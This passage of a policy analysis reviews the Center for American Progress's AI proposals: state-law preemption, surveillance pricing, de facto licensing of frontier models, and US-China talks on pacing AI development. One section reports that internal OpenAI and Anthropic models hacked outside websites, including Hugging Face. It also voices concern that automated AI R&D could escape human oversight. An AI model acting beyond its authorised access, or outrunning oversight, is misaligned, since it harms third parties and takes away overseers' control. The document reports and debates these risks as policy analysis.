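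CAP's best argument is that enforcement after the fact depends on someone noticing the harm. New York City's 2023 law on AI in hiring offers some evidence. The city agency responsible cannot start investigations itself, and as of 2024 it had reported no complaints. Kelley and Rogers (2025), in *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace*, treat this as an example of failed regulation. It also fits CAP's concern, since people who do not know how an algorithm judged them are unlikely to complain. But it is hard to tell from a lack of complaints alone whether discrimination is hidden or absent.

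Existing powers also have gaps that agencies cannot fix. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office found that financial regulators were overseeing AI with their existing frameworks, but that the credit union regulator's main tools were limited. The regulator has no power to examine the technology companies that credit unions rely on. CAP and GFI could recommend AI audits of credit unions, but only Congress can extend the regulator's power to those companies.

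### What agencies carried out

Agencies acted on a few of the recommendations, though there is little sign that they did so because of CAP. The closest match came from the CFPB. Phillips and Conner had recommended that the bureau tell companies that sell worker surveillance software when they must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people rights over reports that others use to judge them. In October 2024, the bureau issued guidance applying the act to many of the outside reports and scores that employers use to assess workers.

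CAP had direct access to the bureau. According to Axios, the bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, was due to appear at the report's release event. But the bureau had been publishing on worker surveillance since June 2023, so it may well have issued the guidance anyway. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, under new leadership.

The advice on avoiding dependence on one AI company fared better. OMB included protections against such dependence in a purchasing memorandum in autumn 2024, and Trump's OMB kept similar protections when it replaced the memorandum in April 2025. CAP deserves little credit for this, since M-24-10 had encouraged competition and interoperability before CAP's report came out.

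Neither the two rules described in detail above nor the rule for contractors reached the proposal stage. The Labor Department did publish principles and best practices for employers using AI, but these came from Biden's executive order, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence* notes.

CAP published the report seven months before Biden left office, too late for agencies to finish most new rules but early enough for them to issue guidance. Axios noted on the day of the release that agencies were already short of staff and money, and that a Republican administration could undo their work.

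Since then, some of the same powers have passed to officials with different aims. The Wage and Hour Division, which would be responsible for the pay-records rule, is now run by Andrew Rogers, who co-wrote the critique of workplace AI regulation. In November 2025, the CFPB used its power under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to propose removing liability for lending practices that have discriminatory effects but no discriminatory intent. Phillips and Conner had relied on that liability in their argument against biased lending models.

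### Surveillance pricing under a Republican FTC

CAP has kept asking for executive action even from agencies run by its opponents. On August 19, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on personalized pricing, in which companies use personal data to estimate what each customer will pay and set prices accordingly. CAP and other critics call this surveillance pricing. Durbin (2026) reported in *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* that companies would have to disclose the practice clearly and say what types of data they use. Otherwise, they could be breaking the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices.

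The proposal from the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was surprising. In January 2025, he had opposed releasing the staff's early findings on surveillance pricing, and he later closed a request for public comments more than two months early, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*. He now said that customers expect a listed price to be the same for everyone, but that the FTC had no power to ban personalized pricing outright.

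David Dayen, in *The American Prospect*, objected that a company could satisfy the policy just by disclosing what it does. CAP agreed that disclosure was not enough. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing*, published on September 24, Shahi and her co-authors urged the FTC to limit harmful uses of personal data and give consumers real control over how companies use that data to set prices.

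This applies the 2024 method to an agency that the earlier report left out. The FTC's disclosure policy relies mainly on its power over deception, since a customer who sees a price assumes that everyone else sees it too. Limits on the use of data would probably have to rely on its power over unfairness. Congress has defined a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Secretly charging a new parent more for a thermometer might qualify. A disclosed system that gives poorer customers lower prices would be much harder to challenge, and after *Loper Bright* the FTC could not expect judges to defer to its view of what counts as unfair.

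NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, asked the FTC to withdraw even the narrower policy, arguing that the agency had no evidence of a widespread problem, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026).

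## State AI laws and control of frontier models under Trump

Apart from the FTC's pricing policy, CAP has mostly opposed how President Trump and his allies in Congress want to use federal power over AI. The first big fight was over state laws. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, and in June the Senate took up a similar ban. The effect would have been close to preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, but Congress would not have replaced the state rules with federal ones.

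### The Senate's pause on state AI laws

Senate drafters put the ban inside the law for a $42.45 billion program that helps states extend broadband. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee described it as a condition of funding, so a state that turned down the money could keep its AI laws. CAP's Nicole Alvarez argued in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* (2025) that the ban applied whether or not a state took the money. In her reading, the sentence imposing the ban did not mention funding and covered every "eligible entity", which meant every state, while the funding clauses only added a penalty.

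Her reading also mattered for Senate procedure. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate by simple majority but excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A nationwide ban on state laws would probably break that rule.

On June 25, the committee released a new version that it called a "temporary pause". Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, said it applied only to states that chose to seek part of a new $500 million. Conner and Alvarez replied in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that the conditions covered money under "this section", and that this section created the whole broadband program. The Commerce Department had promised states the original money but released very little of it. Under the new text, every state would have to certify that it was complying with the pause,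 and the department could freeze or take back the grant of any state that was not.

Conner and Alvarez thought the department would more likely take the simpler step of refusing to approve a state's final spending plan until the state accepted the pause. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's post that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws" supported their view, because an optional program was unlikely to do that.

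CAP said a new draft on June 27 fixed nearly all the funding problems it had identified. CAP probably deserves little credit, because the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, had already told Cruz to rewrite the text. Cruz then negotiated a five-year version of the pause with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who soon turned against it because she thought it would let technology companies keep exploiting children and artists. On July 1, senators voted 99–1 for an amendment to remove the pause. Blackburn had sponsored it with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

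The margin makes the Senate look more opposed to preemption than it was. CAP itself later attributed the defeat to how Cruz had drafted the pause to fit the reconciliation rules.

### Preemption after the vote

Trump's AI Action Plan, published three weeks later, directed OMB to work with agencies so that they consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, according to EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025). CAP cited the plan's reference to "states with burdensome AI regulations" as a sign that preemption remained an administration priority.

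That comment comes from CAP's main report on the subject, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (November 2025). CAP accepts some preemption but wants a federal "floor", meaning national protections that states may exceed. Its model is the Clean Air Act, which long allowed California to set stricter vehicle standards. The Senate's pause had no floor. It also banned laws that "regulate" AI while allowing those that "facilitate" it, a distinction that courts would have struggled to apply. Because it had no exemption for criminal law, it might have blocked Utah's law against AI-generated child sexual abuse images.

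After Republicans failed to get preemption into the annual defense bill, Trump tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told agencies to withhold certain grants from states whose laws were "onerous". In *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* (2025), Conner argued that only Congress can preempt state law and that the order was mainly a threat. Lawsuits take months or years, so a state might drop a bill to avoid the expense. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had promised to leave child safety and data center laws alone, but the order exempted those laws only from its proposed legislation, not from the lawsuits or grant cuts.

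In 2024, CAP had itself suggested attaching AI conditions to federal grants, but those conditions concerned how recipients used AI, not which laws a state passed.

Supporters of a single national rule have a reasonable case. When Trump signed the order, he said companies needed "a central source of approval" and could not go to California, New York and other places separately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the state rules.

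The case against state-by-state regulation is most convincing for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. A company trains such a model once and releases it nationwide, so the strictest state could set the rule for everyone, and two states could require incompatible tests. The case is weaker for uses of AI in hiring or insurance, where companies already deal with different laws in each state.

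CAP admits that small companies' worries about the cost of compliance "may not be baseless", but argues that the industry helped create the patchwork of state laws by opposing federal privacy bills, and that Congress can step in if those laws conflict. Few state AI laws had taken effect when CAP wrote this, so neither side had much evidence of what a patchwork costs.

CAP continued its opposition in April 2026 with an event called *Preemption of State AI Laws Is Not the Path Forward*. Two months later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, as WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, reported. The draft offered more in return than the Senate's pause had. Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and states could not enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three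 years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This falls short of the floor CAP asked for, because states could not go further on model development during those years.

### The SANDBOX Act

Cruz also wants to loosen federal rules. His *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let companies apply to the White House science office for waivers to test AI products or offer them to consumers. If an agency did not respond within 90 days, the waiver would take effect automatically, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the bill. Waivers would last up to two years, with extensions for up to ten, and the science office's director could overrule an agency's refusal.

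In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026, Alvarez and Conner called the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's defenders can point out that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*, it would not protect companies from civil liability and the program would expire after 12 years unless Congress renewed it.

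A trial period can be useful when an old rule needlessly blocks a safe product. The override is harder to defend because it would give the final decision to a White House office that knows much less about, say, lending or medical devices than the agency that wrote the rule. It would also undercut CAP's 2024 agenda, because after an agency wrote an AI rule under existing law, the White House could waive it for the companies that mattered most.

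### How a voluntary framework became de facto licensing

While the administration was trying to free companies from state rules, it took much more control of frontier models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agencies were then to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The order stated that nothing in the section containing these instructions authorized "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

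Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research group, described this as a ban on foreigners using Fable. In practice, the public lost access for weeks, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a wider launch in early July. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

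In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 6, 2026), Conner argued that these steps amounted to de facto licensing, a formally voluntary process that in practice decides when a company may release a frontier model. OpenAI may have agreed to the limits, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by an author at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, had already called the program a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime."

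There is good evidence that the government controlled when two important models reached the public. It is less clear whether the government has built a lasting system, because both cases came before the framework was finished, and the one against Anthropic used export controls instead of the framework. In October, Conner was still writing about the system's "many open questions."

The legal basis is also doubtful. The executive order did not invoke any law that would allow mandatory licensing, and an analysis in Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose licensing without such a law. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called export controls "a strained fit" for the action against Anthropic. The Commerce Department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have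 created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These doubts do not weaken Conner's argument much, because a company that needs the government's goodwill may comply with a request even if it would win in court.

Conner wants Congress to hold hearings and write a framework for frontier models, which might include giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict one. Whatever law a president relied on, any restriction would come with:

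- mandatory disclosure;
- judicial review and access to the courts;
- possibly a way for Congress to override it.

The override would be the hardest of these to make work. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel an executive action without passing a bill and sending it to the president, who could veto it. A restriction that expired unless Congress renewed it would avoid the problem.

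### The power, the secrecy or this president

CAP had wanted the government to have much of this power. In 2023, it asked for legislation requiring government approval before companies deployed AI for the highest-risk uses, and in 2024 it suggested studying whether emergency powers could apply to a dangerous American model. In the August article, Conner does not object to the power itself. He acknowledges that CAP had foreseen a need to act against a model, and concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

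CAP's 2024 proposal for an emergency plan included safeguards against secrecy. The Trump administration restricted two companies' models without public rules, and then kept the framework secret as well.

Distrust of Trump clearly matters too. Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, early access to a new model before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened. He can point to a real dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which had been going on since February. The department wanted to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and Conner had taken Anthropic's side in a March essay for *The UnPopulist*.

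Still, he says that sole control should not belong to this president "or any president," and his safeguards would bind a Democrat equally. The core objection seems to be to unchecked power, which Trump's record makes more urgent.

Conner's complaint that Trump acted "without any explicit statutory authority" fits badly with CAP's 2024 report, which was largely about finding new uses for old laws. Most of the report's proposals would have gone through public rulemaking, which is an important difference from Trump's actions. But the emergency powers proposal would not have, and its legal basis was at least as strained as that of the export controls.

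### Pacing the frontier

A month later, CAP went further on extreme risk than it had before. In 2023, Conner had rejected a pause in AI training. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (September 10, 2026), he, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz urged the two governments to discuss moderating the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work could keep up.

Two events that summer had made loss of control an urgent concern for Conner and his co-authors. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Then more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the U.S. government to support international efforts to pace automated AI R&D, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces their successors. Both companies endorsed the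 letter. Conner and his co-authors feared that such automation could speed up development beyond human oversight, and that people might lose control of models well before AI could fully improve itself. They thought safety researchers did not have enough time.

U.S. and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI later in September, before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. CAP proposed five results to aim for:

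- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a narrow shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require pacing;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on aligning and controlling AI;
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side, had dismissed the idea of a pause two days earlier. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", he said. CAP answered that his objection depended on China refusing to cooperate, which the United States could test by asking. It argued that the two countries could negotiate out of self-interest without trusting each other. China's Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten that, whichever country built it. Xi had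 also said that AI should always stay under human control.

This is a good argument for holding talks but a weaker one for expecting an agreement. CAP does not say what pacing would involve or how either country could check that the other was doing it. It mentions critics who think an agreement would be impossible to monitor, but responds mainly that discussion has little downside. The publication proposal is also less safe than CAP suggests. CAP says better control techniques are not a long-term competitive advantage, but a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful, commercially and militarily.

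CAP also supported its case by citing the secret licensing system, which it had criticized at home, as a sign that Washington was willing to act. When Chinese state television demanded outside audits of American AI companies, CAP pointed to an Illinois law that will require them from 2028. CAP had defended state laws of this kind, which a broad preemption bill might remove.

The September summit apparently produced little on AI. In an October 1 scorecard, Fritz and Michael Clark of the Center for American Progress concluded that the administration had failed to secure "meaningful wins" on AI or several other subjects. This assessment comes from a political opponent of the administration, and Fritz had helped write the proposals.

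Other critics object to slowing AI at all. Stratfor, a geopolitical intelligence company, warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (June 2026) that Trump's limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. CAP has noted a related problem, that the administration exempted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, from its framework. Daniel Castro, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), contrasts an alliance of progressives and populists who want to limit the pace of AI with a coalition that would speed up its adoption. In a September 2026 analysis, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman of R Street called the Sanders-Casar bill, a Senate and House proposal to ban superintelligence, "AI authoritarianism," but the bill goes much further than CAP does.

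Criticism has also come from the left. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money, and ask why Democrats do not just use existing laws. CAP's own position on existing laws in 2024 was close to theirs. The companies' possible financial motive is a good reason to be careful with their endorsements, which CAP treats as evidence of danger, but it does not explain away the hacking incidents.

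### A joint select committee

Congress was slow to respond. In mid-September, some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). In October, Baird proposed a commission with public and private members, citing the one that investigated the September 11 attacks as a precedent. She also wanted some measures immediately, including independent reviewers embedded in AI companies.

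In late 2026, CAP called for a joint select committee, a temporary body of House and Senate members whose powers Congress decides, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. CAP described the potential threat to the world from automated AI R&D as "significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively". In 2011, Congress created a joint select committee to reduce the federal deficit and guaranteed its bill a quick vote, but the members could not agree on a bill.
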